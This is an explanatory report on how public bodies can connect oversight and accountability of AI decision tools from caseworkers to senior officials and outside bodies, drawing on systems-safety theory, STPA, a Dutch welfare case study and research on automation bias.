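# Linking AI oversight in public bodies, from frontline staff to senior managers and outside bodies

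## Oversight, accountability and the levels of a public body

Public bodies in many countries use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which businesses an inspector visits, what care a disabled person gets and how police treat a suspect. An official often still takes the final decision. Other people also have some duty to watch over the system: a line manager, a risk officer, an internal auditor, the head of the body, a minister or elected council, and outsiders such as an ombudsman. Each knows different things about how the system behaves and has power over different parts of it. Vertical integration means linking these levels, so that decisions made higher up shape practice below and information from below shapes decisions higher up. Discussions of the subject rely mainly on two ideas, human oversight and accountability, and both have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

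### An invented benefits office

Suppose a regional office decides 4,000 claims for housing support a month. It has forty caseworkers in four teams of ten, and each caseworker decides about 100 claims. A private supplier built the office's AI tool, which uses the application and the claimant's earnings records to recommend "grant" or "refuse", with a confidence score and a line of reasons. The caseworker decides and may override the recommendation. In a normal month the office refuses 800 claims, one in five.

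Suppose the tool has a fault. When an employer pays several months of arrears at once, it treats the lump sum as an ordinary monthly wage and recommends refusal. This affects 80 claims a month that the office should grant, or two of each caseworker's 100. If every caseworker follows the tool, monthly refusals rise from 800 to 880, and over a year 960 people are refused money they are legally entitled to.

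The example resembles one in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. In the EDPS's example, a welfare eligibility system detects a conflict between income records and the income a claimant declared. Such a system should alert a human and, where necessary, hand over the case. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, since a system can register high uncertainty and still continue if nobody built in a way to pass the case to a person.

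### What each level sees and can change

| Level | What people there see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff (caseworkers) | One claim at a time, with payslips and the claimant's own account | The decision on that claim |
| Line managers | Monthly totals for a team: decisions, refusals, overrides, delays | Workloads, local guidance, how much checking the team does |
| Risk and audit staff | Test results, risk reports, samples of past decisions | Little directly; they advise, question and recommend, and some can halt a system |
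| Senior officials | A briefing on the whole office | Budgets, staffing, the supplier's contract, whether the office uses the tool at all |
| Ministers or elected members | A short briefing, constituents' letters, press reports | Policy, funding, pressure on the head of the office |
| Outside bodies (tribunals, ombudsmen, auditors, regulators) | Appeals and complaints, and records they ask for | A tribunal can overturn a decision; an ombudsman or auditor mostly recommends |

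People at each level see the arrears fault differently. A caseworker meets it twice a month and has the payslip that would expose it, but two odd cases in a hundred may seem like bad luck. A line manager sees a team's refusals rise from 200 to 220. If each claim had an independent one-in-five chance of refusal, chance alone would typically move that figure by about 13 in either direction (one standard deviation), so 220 is unremarkable. Across the whole office, refusals rise from 800 to 880, an increase more than three times the typical variation of about 25. The fault therefore first stands out from chance variation in the total that reaches senior officials. That total doesn't show the cause, though, and a change in who applied could equally raise refusals. The ombudsman hears only from people who complain.

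Frontline officials have more power in this arrangement than their rank suggests. Lipsky (1998), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, describes them as public employees with considerable discretion over how they treat clients who did not choose to be there. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution rather than simply reducing or increasing it. Their argument is mainly conceptual, with a few illustrative cases, but it fits the benefits office, where whoever sets the income threshold in the tool now makes a single judgement for everyone that forty caseworkers used to make separately. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian federal government's public list of its AI systems, draws a similar point from earlier research, which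 found responsibility shifting among frontline workers, technical systems and administrative hierarchies.

Governments have also started to require named digital or AI leads near the top of public bodies. According to the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a US policy of April 2025 requires federal agencies to identify a Chief AI Officer, who advises senior leaders and coordinates the agency's AI work. A UK government blueprint requires every public sector organisation to have a digital leader on its executive committee by 2026. Such a post puts someone with technical knowledge in the meetings where budgets and contracts are settled, but it doesn't by itself ensure that frontline evidence, such as the payslips, reaches those meetings.

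### Human oversight

Researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) after a seminar in 2025. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, a colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer. Somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation.

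Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight means checking single outputs and correcting or stopping them before they do harm. In the benefits office, a caseworker compares a recommended refusal with the payslip and grants the claim.
- Systemic oversight means watching results over many cases in order to change the system, the task, the people's roles or the organisation. An analyst sorts the month's refusals by type of income, finds the arrears cases and asks the supplier to repair the tool.
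- Compliance oversight means checking that the system and its use meet legal and contractual duties, and enforcing them. A compliance officer establishes that the refusals breach the benefit rules and requires the office to stop using the tool for claimants with arrears.

In their worked example, which is about hiring, an AI system transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. It does worse when the sound is poor or the applicant's first language isn't English. The hiring manager sees the transcription error rate for one applicant and can ignore the score. A technician sees how scores differ between groups of applicants and can stop the scoring module. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness, and can also stop the module and suggest a repair. Each reports to the other two. Writing this down exposed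 a risk the researchers had not set out to find, that two formally designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

These layers are kinds of work, and they don't match ranks one for one. A team manager does real-time oversight when correcting a letter before it goes out, and systemic oversight when reading through fifty old decisions for a pattern. Gaube and colleagues also describe the people in their model as roles, and say that one person can fill several.

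Overseers at every layer go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The loop breaks if the relevant information doesn't reach them, or if they miss it or misread it. It also breaks if they lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if no intervention is feasible in the circumstances. For example, a caseworker with the power to override can't use it in practice if checking a wage history takes forty minutes and their quota allows fifteen.

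Other writers define oversight more narrowly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that approving every output does not in itself make a person an overseer. An overseer must also be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. A caseworker who signs off every decision is part of the system, and oversees it only if those further conditions are met. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, go further and reserve "control" for operational measures before or during use, while "oversight" covers review after the fact and work on policy or governance. In their terms, the caseworker who catches the wrong refusal is exercising control rather than oversight. Their distinction is useful to engineers, who need to know whether a safeguard prevents a failure or only finds it later. The broader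 definition used by Gaube and colleagues suits a public body better, because the caseworker's correction and the analyst's monthly count concern the same fault, and using separate terms for them makes it easier to miss the connection.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the only psychological bias the Act mentions is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also note that the duty to help overseers stay aware of this bias falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The body that uses the system has a separate duty to assign competent people to oversee it. Yet automation bias stems partly from motivation and organisation, which the supplier of the benefits tool cannot change.

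An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, described a case in which real-time oversight worked as intended. A social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different". She caught the error when she read it. Otherwise, the interviewee said, the person might not have received the right care plan. The social worker's check corrected one summary, but she could not learn from it whether colleagues were getting similar errors.

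### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be an official or a whole agency, and a forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. This definition is narrower than ordinary political usage, in which "accountable" is mostly a compliment, and an observer can check whether a relationship meets it. A later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise officials.

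The definition separates accountability from transparency and consultation. Publishing the benefits tool's error rate on a website is transparency, which supports accountability but isn't enough for it, because no particular forum has to ask about the figure. Meeting claimants' groups before the launch is consultation, because accountability concerns past conduct. Consequences need only be possible, and they may be informal, such as a difficult appearance in front of television cameras. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" partly so that the definition would include ombudsmen. They can expose bad administration and propose remedies but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

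Four words that people often use interchangeably come apart in the benefits office:

- *Oversight*: the analyst charts refusals each month, looking for trouble, with a route to get the tool changed.
- *Control*: the head of the office orders staff to stop using the tool for claimants with arrears. Control, for Bovens, means having power over something, and an order of this kind requires nobody to explain anything.
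- *Responsibility*: checking the wage history is part of a caseworker's job, and stays so whether or not anyone ever asks about it.
- *Accountability*: a parliamentary committee summons the head of the office to explain 960 wrong refusals, questions the explanation and publishes a verdict.

Accountability relations also form a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and those given power answer to those who delegated it. Everyone in the middle is a forum for the people below and an actor before the people above. A team manager who asks a caseworker about a refusal on Monday may have to explain the team's refusals to a director on Friday, and can pass on only what came out on Monday. The chain is hard to follow from outside because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a decision that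 a forum struggles to establish who did what. For the benefits tool, those people include the supplier's engineers, the official who signed the contract, whoever set the threshold and the caseworker. The accountability gaps that can result are among the main reasons for linking the levels.

### How public bodies differ from firms

A company with a faulty AI tool has overseers and managers, just as a public body does. Public bodies differ in what they owe the people they make decisions about, in those people's lack of alternatives, and in who is ultimately accountable.

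Public law commonly requires an authority to give reasons for its decisions. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, calls this duty a pillar of administrative law, designed to let individuals challenge decisions and courts review them. In the UK, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, benefit claimants have a right to a written explanation of any decision that carries a right of appeal. In China, according to Xixin Wang's *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), Article 38 of the Administrative Licensing Law requires an agency that refuses a licence to explain why and tell the applicant how to contest the refusal. Firms must explain their decisions in some situations, for instance under data protection law, but public bodies must do so routinely. It is not enough for a benefits office to say that "the tool recommended refusal". A letter stating that the claimant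 earned a particular sum in March lets her reply that the sum was five months' arrears, so the duty to give reasons also helps to find errors.

Claimants also cannot go elsewhere, because nobody else pays housing support. A shop whose software treats customers badly will lose sales, but the office's caseload stays the same however badly its tool performs, and some of the people it wrongly refuses will give up. The office therefore has to use appeals, complaints and its own checks to find the problems that a firm would notice from lost sales.

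The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability*, an explainer from a British think tank, sets out the UK convention that a secretary of state, as political head of a department, answers to parliament for everything it does. The minister must explain the department's actions and, where necessary, apologise or put things right. This does not make the minister at fault for every error, and critics of the convention object that no minister could supervise it all. Thomas Dugdale, the agriculture minister, nevertheless resigned in 1954 over the Crichel Down affair, in which his officials had treated a landowner unfairly without his knowledge. Senior officials answer to parliament separately for spending and efficiency. Before other committees, they represent their ministers and may not offer personal opinions on policy, which leaves them little room to say who decided what.

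These arrangements came under strain in 2020, when school exams were cancelled and England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, and that Ofqual responded to the Royal Statistical Society's offer of help with non-disclosure agreements. After the outcry, the head of Ofqual and the most senior official at the Department for Education resigned under government pressure, while the education secretary stayed. The Institute for Government records that both officials left before parliament had received any clear account of what had happened or who was ultimately responsible. By Bovens's definition, the first half of accountability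 was missing, because the forum never got the explanation it needed to judge whether the right officials had suffered the consequences.

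## What it means to link the levels

Part of what went wrong at Ofqual was the connections between levels. Researchers who study accidents in factories, ships and power stations have a theory about such connections, and this report takes the term "vertical integration" from their work.

### The definition

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, set out the theory in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He described control of a dangerous process as spread across several levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, its staff and the work itself. Laws, regulations, company policy and plans pass down through the levels, gaining local detail at each one, while work logs, incident reports and reviews pass back up. Rasmussen complained that academic disciplines usually study one level each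 and called for studies of the "vertical interaction" among the levels.

*Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "vertical integration" for the process by which decisions passing down and information passing up keep a system safe. Both directions have to work, so an observer can test any public body with two checks. The first is whether caseworkers do anything differently because of a rule that senior officials made. The second is whether anyone above the caseworkers decided anything differently because of an error the caseworkers know about.

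A hierarchy settles who may give orders to whom, which is different from linking the levels. Orders can pass down it perfectly while the head of the body knows nothing about errors.

Centralisation moves decisions up to fewer people and can weaken the links between levels. Rasmussen's example is a firm whose planners work from last year's results and revise their plan only after the period ends. Engineers call this open-loop control, and it copes only with disturbances that the planners foresaw. In closed-loop control, information about results keeps returning to whoever decides. Rasmussen saw this idea in laws that state the result a company must achieve and leave the detailed rules to people who know the workplace. Under these laws, regulators check that performance information comes back. A public body can therefore delegate a great deal and still keep its levels well linked.

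Coordination between departments connects parts of an organisation at the same level. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) describes a failure of such coordination in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued many parents as fraudsters. Several divisions entered suspicions about citizens in a central database, each following its own standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had registered, changed or acted on an entry. A shared standard would have helped with that even if the information reaching the minister had stayed the same.

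Economists call it "vertical integration" when a firm owns successive stages of production, as when a carmaker buys a steelworks. A benefits office that built its own AI tool instead of buying one would be more integrated in that sense, but its head might still never see a count of the tool's errors.

### Two offices with the same chart

Imagine two copies of the invented benefits office, with the same organisation chart and the same tool, which still wrongly recommends refusal in 80 arrears cases a month. In both offices, each of the 40 caseworkers receives two of these faulty recommendations a month, spots one and overrides it. Each office therefore corrects 40 of the cases and gets the other 40 wrong.

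In office A, the caseworker's reason for the override stays in the claimant's file. The head sees 840 refusals in a month instead of the usual 800, a rise that could be due to chance. Without the caseworkers' overrides the total would be 880, so their good work has made the fault harder for the head to see. Over a year the office wrongly refuses 480 people.

In office B, caseworkers pick a reason for each override from a short list, and an analyst counts the reasons every month. The first count shows 40 overrides for "arrears". The head takes another month to confirm the cause and then orders staff to decide such claims without the tool. By then office B has wrongly refused 80 people. Because it knows the cause, it can search its past refusals for lump-sum wages and reopen those cases.

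Neither the organisation chart nor the count alone explains why office A had 480 wrong refusals and office B had 80. If the analyst reported to a manager with no power over the tool or the supplier's contract, office B would have better information than office A but just as many wrong refusals.

### Feedback and drift

Goode and colleagues condense Rasmussen's framework into seven predictions. Safety depends on the decisions of everyone in the system, and accidents have several contributing causes. Accidents can result from poor vertical integration as well as from deficiencies at a single level. Poor integration arises from a lack of feedback, because people can't see how their decisions interact with those made at other levels. The other three predictions concern drift, which Rasmussen called migration. Work practices change under pressure of cost and effort, this can happen at several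 levels, and the system's defences weaken gradually.

Rasmussen illustrated the feedback problem with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people dealt with the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel, and each tried to save money in their own area. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers reduced the ship's stability, while time pressure and the layout of the berth changed how the crew docked. People in any one department could not easily see that the others were using up the same safety margin.

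In his account, drift happens because managers push for lower costs and staff look for the way of working that takes least effort. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, and under these pressures the variations together move their work towards the limit of acceptable performance. Extra safeguards do not reliably stop this drift, because breaking one of several defences usually has no visible effect.

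In the benefits office, caseworkers might stop opening payslips when the tool reports high confidence, because a quality team samples their decisions anyway. The quality team might halve its sample because it finds so few errors. Each change looks safe to people who assume that the other check is intact. Office B's reporting form could also become less reliable, and as Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Caseworkers short of time might always choose the first reason on the list. The monthly count for arrears could then fall from 40 to 10, and the head could take this to mean that the supplier had repaired the tool.

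Rasmussen did not think stricter instructions would solve this. People practically never follow rules to the letter, he argued, and civil servants can even strike by doing so. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. Safety campaigns counter drift only while they last. He preferred to identify the limits of safe operation, show them to the people doing the work and let those people practise near them. For a caseworker, that could mean seeing which types of claim the tool gets wrong and how long a proper check takes.

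Practitioners trying to link levels may plan for communication but overlook feedback. Goode and colleagues ran two workshops with 30 practitioners from Australia's outdoor activity sector, using an analysis of 364 incidents that had caused injuries. Seven groups produced ten prevention plans, all of which called for changes at three or more levels. Seven plans fully met the researchers' standard for moving information between and within levels. None gave decision-makers feedback on the effects of their decisions, and only two included a way to notice safeguards weakening. The researchers rated the written plans but did not test whether they reduced injuries.

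### Leveson's control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which also treats safety as a matter of control. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes STAMP's basic unit as a feedback loop in which a controller, either a person or a program, acts on a process. The controller has beliefs about the current state of the process, which Leveson calls a process model. Feedback from the process updates these beliefs, and the controller uses them to choose its next action. An organisation consists of many such loops, stacked so that each level sets limits for the one below and receives information from it.

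Losses occur when this control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. In discussing the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, Leveson points to a control board that gave operators inaccurate information and a culture that discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward. Feedback was poor both in the control room and between the site and its managers.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a smaller example from an Austrian university, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. The best remedy was to add this missing feedback, because sturdier pedals or more training would not have addressed the cause. A caseworker who never learns which of her refusals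 a tribunal overturned is also missing feedback.

Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, list four conditions for effective control. In the benefits office they apply to the caseworker and to the head of the office in different forms:

| What a controller needs | Caseworker, deciding a claim | Head of the office, deciding how staff use the tool |
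|---|---|---|
| A goal, with limits | Grant every claim that meets the rules | Keep wrongful refusals below a stated number |
| A way to act | The power to override, and time to use it | The power to restrict the tool and enforce the supplier's contract |
| A correct picture of the process | Knowing that the tool misreads arrears | Knowing which types of claim the tool handles badly |
| Feedback | Payslips, and the results of appeals against her decisions | Counts of overrides and successful appeals, sorted by reason |

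Staff who have authority and information can still do harm if they misunderstand the process. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as Enbergs and colleagues recount, caseworkers at the national debt collection centre believed that a ticked box labelled "1x1" meant fraud had been verified, and that the person therefore had no right to a personal payment plan. The box meant only that the case needed further assessment.

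### Four steps for finding weak links

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding such weaknesses before they cause losses. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, names four steps. Applied to the benefits office, they might run as follows:

1. *Define the purpose of the analysis.* The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them. The loss here is that someone entitled to support doesn't get it. One hazard is that staff rely on recommendations whose error rate nobody knows.
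2. *Model the control structure.* They draw who controls what, by which actions, and what feedback returns. In office A, an arrow carries total refusals up to the head, and no arrow carries the reasons for overrides.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes four types. The head might never restrict the tool, might issue a harmful order such as "accept all high-confidence recommendations", might restrict the tool months too late, or might lift the restriction before the supplier has repaired the fault.
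4. *Identify loss scenarios.* They work out how an unsafe action could come about. For example, the head lifts the restriction because the count of arrears overrides has fallen, when in fact caseworkers have stopped choosing that reason on the form.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more, at lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and identifying more possible accidents does not necessarily mean that fewer will happen. The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applies STPA to AI coding agents inside a technology company, notes that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources.

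Dutch officials already recognise some of the weaknesses that STPA looks for. Delfos and colleagues interviewed twelve professionals who developed, managed or supervised machine-learning systems in government. The interviewees mentioned unclear responsibilities, a weak safety culture, lack of knowledge among users and managers, poor data and complexity. One described a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions. All the organisations involved had to meet before they discovered that the body receiving the data interpreted it differently from the body that had issued it.

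The interviewees did not mention explicit safety goals, a worked-out control structure or drift towards higher risk, and Delfos and colleagues conclude that these deserve more attention. The interviews support that conclusion only weakly, because the researchers asked broad questions about risks and ways to reduce them, and an official who does watch for drift might not have thought to mention it.

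### The Avola study

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to analyse Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola was developed by an outside contractor, Bizzomate. It applies benefits law as a set of programmed rules that legal experts have validated, and it does not learn from data. The caseworker makes the final decision. The city lists Avola as high-risk in its public register of the algorithms it uses, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the surrounding system people could reconstruct from that entry.

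Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the municipality, three of them on algorithm governance and one as the product owner, who commissions and manages Avola. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman and two for civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The group included no caseworkers, benefit claimants or developers, so the study's account of frontline work comes from people in other roles.

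The researchers interviewed the municipal staff, read internal documents and drafted a map of the system. Six of the eight participants then attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops, one for municipal staff and one for the outsiders. Each participant spent 40 minutes alone annotating a large printed map and answering eleven questions, such as what was missing, and then the group compared their answers and annotations. The researchers merged the six maps into one control structure and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

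Each group knew different parts of the system. Municipal staff added the political levels. The city's aldermen commission Avola, receive the results of its risk assessments, decide whether to approve it and report to the city council. Civil society staff added ways to complain through the data protection authority, the ombudsman and the courts. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments, when, and whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software. Ombudsman staff added a few organisations that citizens could turn to for help, but mostly asked questions.

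The register stated only that the city had completed its assessments. With the municipality's cooperation, the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which recorded that nobody tracked error metrics for Avola. It said that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, a claim that is hard to support without counting them. The researchers' interview questions also quote the assessment as reporting a lack of "proper tools provided for evaluation, auditing, and assurance of the algorithm". Citing an interview with a member of the governance staff, the researchers attribute the thin answers to a shortage of expertise or resources. They found no evidence of fundamental rights violations, and they acknowledge that Bizzomate may have evaluated the tool rigorously without the form showing it.

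The study's four loss scenarios are hypothetical. They start with one caseworker's decision and widen to the public sphere.

| Scenario | What could happen | What the study established |
|---|---|---|
| A. The caseworker | Avola relies on out-of-date records. The caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law", and an eligible person loses benefits. | Caseworkers have the final say. The study did not measure how often they catch errors. |
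| B. The complaints procedure | Staff settle each complaint separately. Nobody sees a pattern or requests a change, so the developer never corrects the fault. | Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case. Nobody tracks error metrics. Incident reports go to Bizzomate, but outsiders could not tell what they contain. |
| C. The ombudsman | The ombudsman asks how Avola applies the law, can't tell from the documents and so can't properly answer the citizen. | The assessment mentions "legal tests" before launch and doesn't describe them. |
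| D. The public sphere | Campaigners or ombudsman staff want to go to court, but a freedom of information request produces no evidence of errors. | The assessment contains no error figures. |

The missing error count would matter to people at several levels. Without it, the developer has less information for deciding what to repair, the aldermen lack a basic figure for judging whether the tool is safe, and campaigners can find little in the documents. Having the count would not prevent scenario A, however, because a caseworker can't learn from a monthly error rate that the records in front of her are out of date, though her managers could later use it to see that such cases were common.

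### How well the model fits politics

Both ombudsman staff members had doubts about the exercise. One said an ombudsman's work is about "the human interest" and mapping systems was "a completely different way of thinking". The other observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. An ombudsman needs to know how a refusal affected someone, such as whether she fell behind with her rent, and a control diagram does not show this. De Troya and colleagues accept the criticism and say such maps are unlikely to address the concerns of the citizens affected.

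People also disagree about what a benefits system should most try to avoid, whereas almost everyone agrees that a refinery should not explode. STPA begins with a list of losses, and de Troya and colleagues include wrongful denial of benefits in theirs. An alderman elected to reduce fraud might begin with payments to ineligible people, and the same four steps could then lead to more checks on claimants. The method is useful because it makes that choice visible, but it doesn't show which choice is right.

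Citizens fit awkwardly into the diagram too. They appear at the bottom, as the people officials make decisions about, but as voters they are also the source of the authority at the top. Some officials interviewed by Delfos and colleagues described citizens as controllers of government AI. Applying their four conditions, the researchers respond that citizens have little insight into the risks, don't understand how the systems work and lack the means to act. Here the engineering model strengthens a democratic argument by identifying what citizens would need before anyone could reasonably expect them to keep the government in check.

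The conflict over blame is harder to settle. System safety discourages blaming individuals, since people who fear blame hide their mistakes and the organisation stops learning. But accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires that whoever is held to account may face consequences. Delfos and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. One of their interviewees recalled a mistake that provoked a heavy political reaction and four years later still made it difficult to develop algorithms openly. A public body can't simply adopt the system safety position, because parliament and the people it has wronged are entitled to an answer.

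Rasmussen would not have expected his framework to transfer automatically. He argued that researchers must analyse control separately for each type of hazard, and the cost pressure in his accident cases came largely from competitive markets. A benefits office instead faces pressure from budgets and caseloads, which could plausibly cause the same kind of drift, but accidents involving ferries and chemical plants are not evidence that it does.

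The Avola workshops give some reason to use the model anyway, provided that its critics take part. The ombudsman staff added less to the map than anyone else, but one of them suggested that outdated data could make Avola's check against government records fail, and the researchers built scenario A around that possibility.

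## What frontline staff can and cannot catch

In the Dutch city that uses Avola, caseworkers have the final say on every claim, yet nobody counts how many of the tool's errors they correct. Laws and official guidance often treat that final say as the main protection against a faulty tool. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from across the world that require or recommend such oversight. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as EU data protection law does for significant decisions. Others require that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, roughly meaning that reviewers can override the tool, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

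For a person checking each case to be a sufficient safeguard, four things have to be true:

1. The reviewer can detect the tool's errors.
2. The reviewer has the time and authority to correct them.
3. The reviewer doesn't add new errors or bias.
4. The errors the reviewer catches include the ones that do the most harm.

Review is formal if someone with the power to change the tool's output sees it before it takes effect. It is effective if people receive fewer wrong decisions, or less harmful ones, than they would if the office simply followed the tool. Anyone can confirm that review is formal by reading the office's procedures, but showing that it is effective takes evidence about results. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that policymakers may confuse "human presence with human judgment".

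### Detecting errors

Most of the research that Green reviewed found that people judge algorithmic outputs poorly, rejecting accurate recommendations and relying on inaccurate ones. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for example, believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

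Two common remedies for automation bias have done little in experiments. Training people and telling them to verify the machine's output does not remove the bias. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result does not reliably help either, and in some studies it made people trust wrong recommendations more. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

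Staff can get worse at catching an AI system's errors as they use it. Spatola, a social psychologist, reports from his own research that people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who relied on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. An office that tests its reviewers in the first week may therefore get a better result than it would six months later.

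There are exceptions. Green cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the errors made by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect and abuse in a Pennsylvania county. Reviewers probably do best when they have evidence that the tool lacks or has misread. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker with a payslip in front of her can see that a wage covers five months. She has no similar way to check a prediction that someone will be out of work for 200 days, because the evidence doesn't exist yet.

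### Time and authority

The benefits caseworker has a quota of fifteen minutes per claim, which gives her 25 hours for her 100 monthly claims. Checking a wage history takes forty minutes, so she can fully check 37 claims if she does nothing on the others. If she picks the 37 at random, she will on average find fewer than one of the two faulty recommendations.

She could do better by checking only the recommended refusals. About 22 of her 100 claims are recommended refusals, and checking them all takes just under fifteen hours. That leaves about eight minutes for each of the other claims, so she would find both arrears cases and probably miss more wrongful grants. But someone above her has to decide whether the office should tolerate more wrongful grants to prevent wrongful refusals, and tell all forty caseworkers.

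Work pressure also affects how willing people are to question a tool. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a suggestion that Spanish police officers question the system's risk scores less as their workload grows. Spatola argues that where time is short and managers set productivity targets, it becomes rational for staff to accept the output. Constantino raised a related concern in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal* (2022), arguing that the proposed AI Act's article on human oversight put little emphasis on what overseers must actually do, and might therefore fail in frontline bodies such as police departments.

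Officials can lack authority even when they are present throughout. Poland's job centres used a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a German research institute, some questions had fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work, and an algorithm turned the resulting score into a profile. Profile I covered 2 per cent of people, II covered 65 per cent and III covered 33 per cent. Although a counsellor conducted the interview, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

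The Polish procedure also made it harder for interviewees to catch errors. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers from interviewees to protect against abuse. Someone who described a sick parent and a lost driving licence could not see which answer the counsellor had chosen for her, so she could not object if it was wrong.

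### Adding new errors and bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict which applicants would do well.

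They then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in the two countries. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, earning more if a chosen applicant performed well. The researchers randomly varied the help they received:

| Group | People | What the AI took into account |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | – |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Age, education, income and an interview score |
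| "Generic" AI | 477 | The same, plus gender and nationality; it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans |

The professionals knew which AI they had. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed its advice as often as the others followed the fair AI's advice. People without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. People with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

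The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They therefore lost much of the benefit of the advice, and its discrimination still influenced their choices.

Such experiments have limits. The participants worked mainly for companies, the sums of money were small, and no claimant could respond with evidence such as a payslip. Thirteen volunteers, interviewed later about their choices, saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, neither of which employees can provide for themselves.

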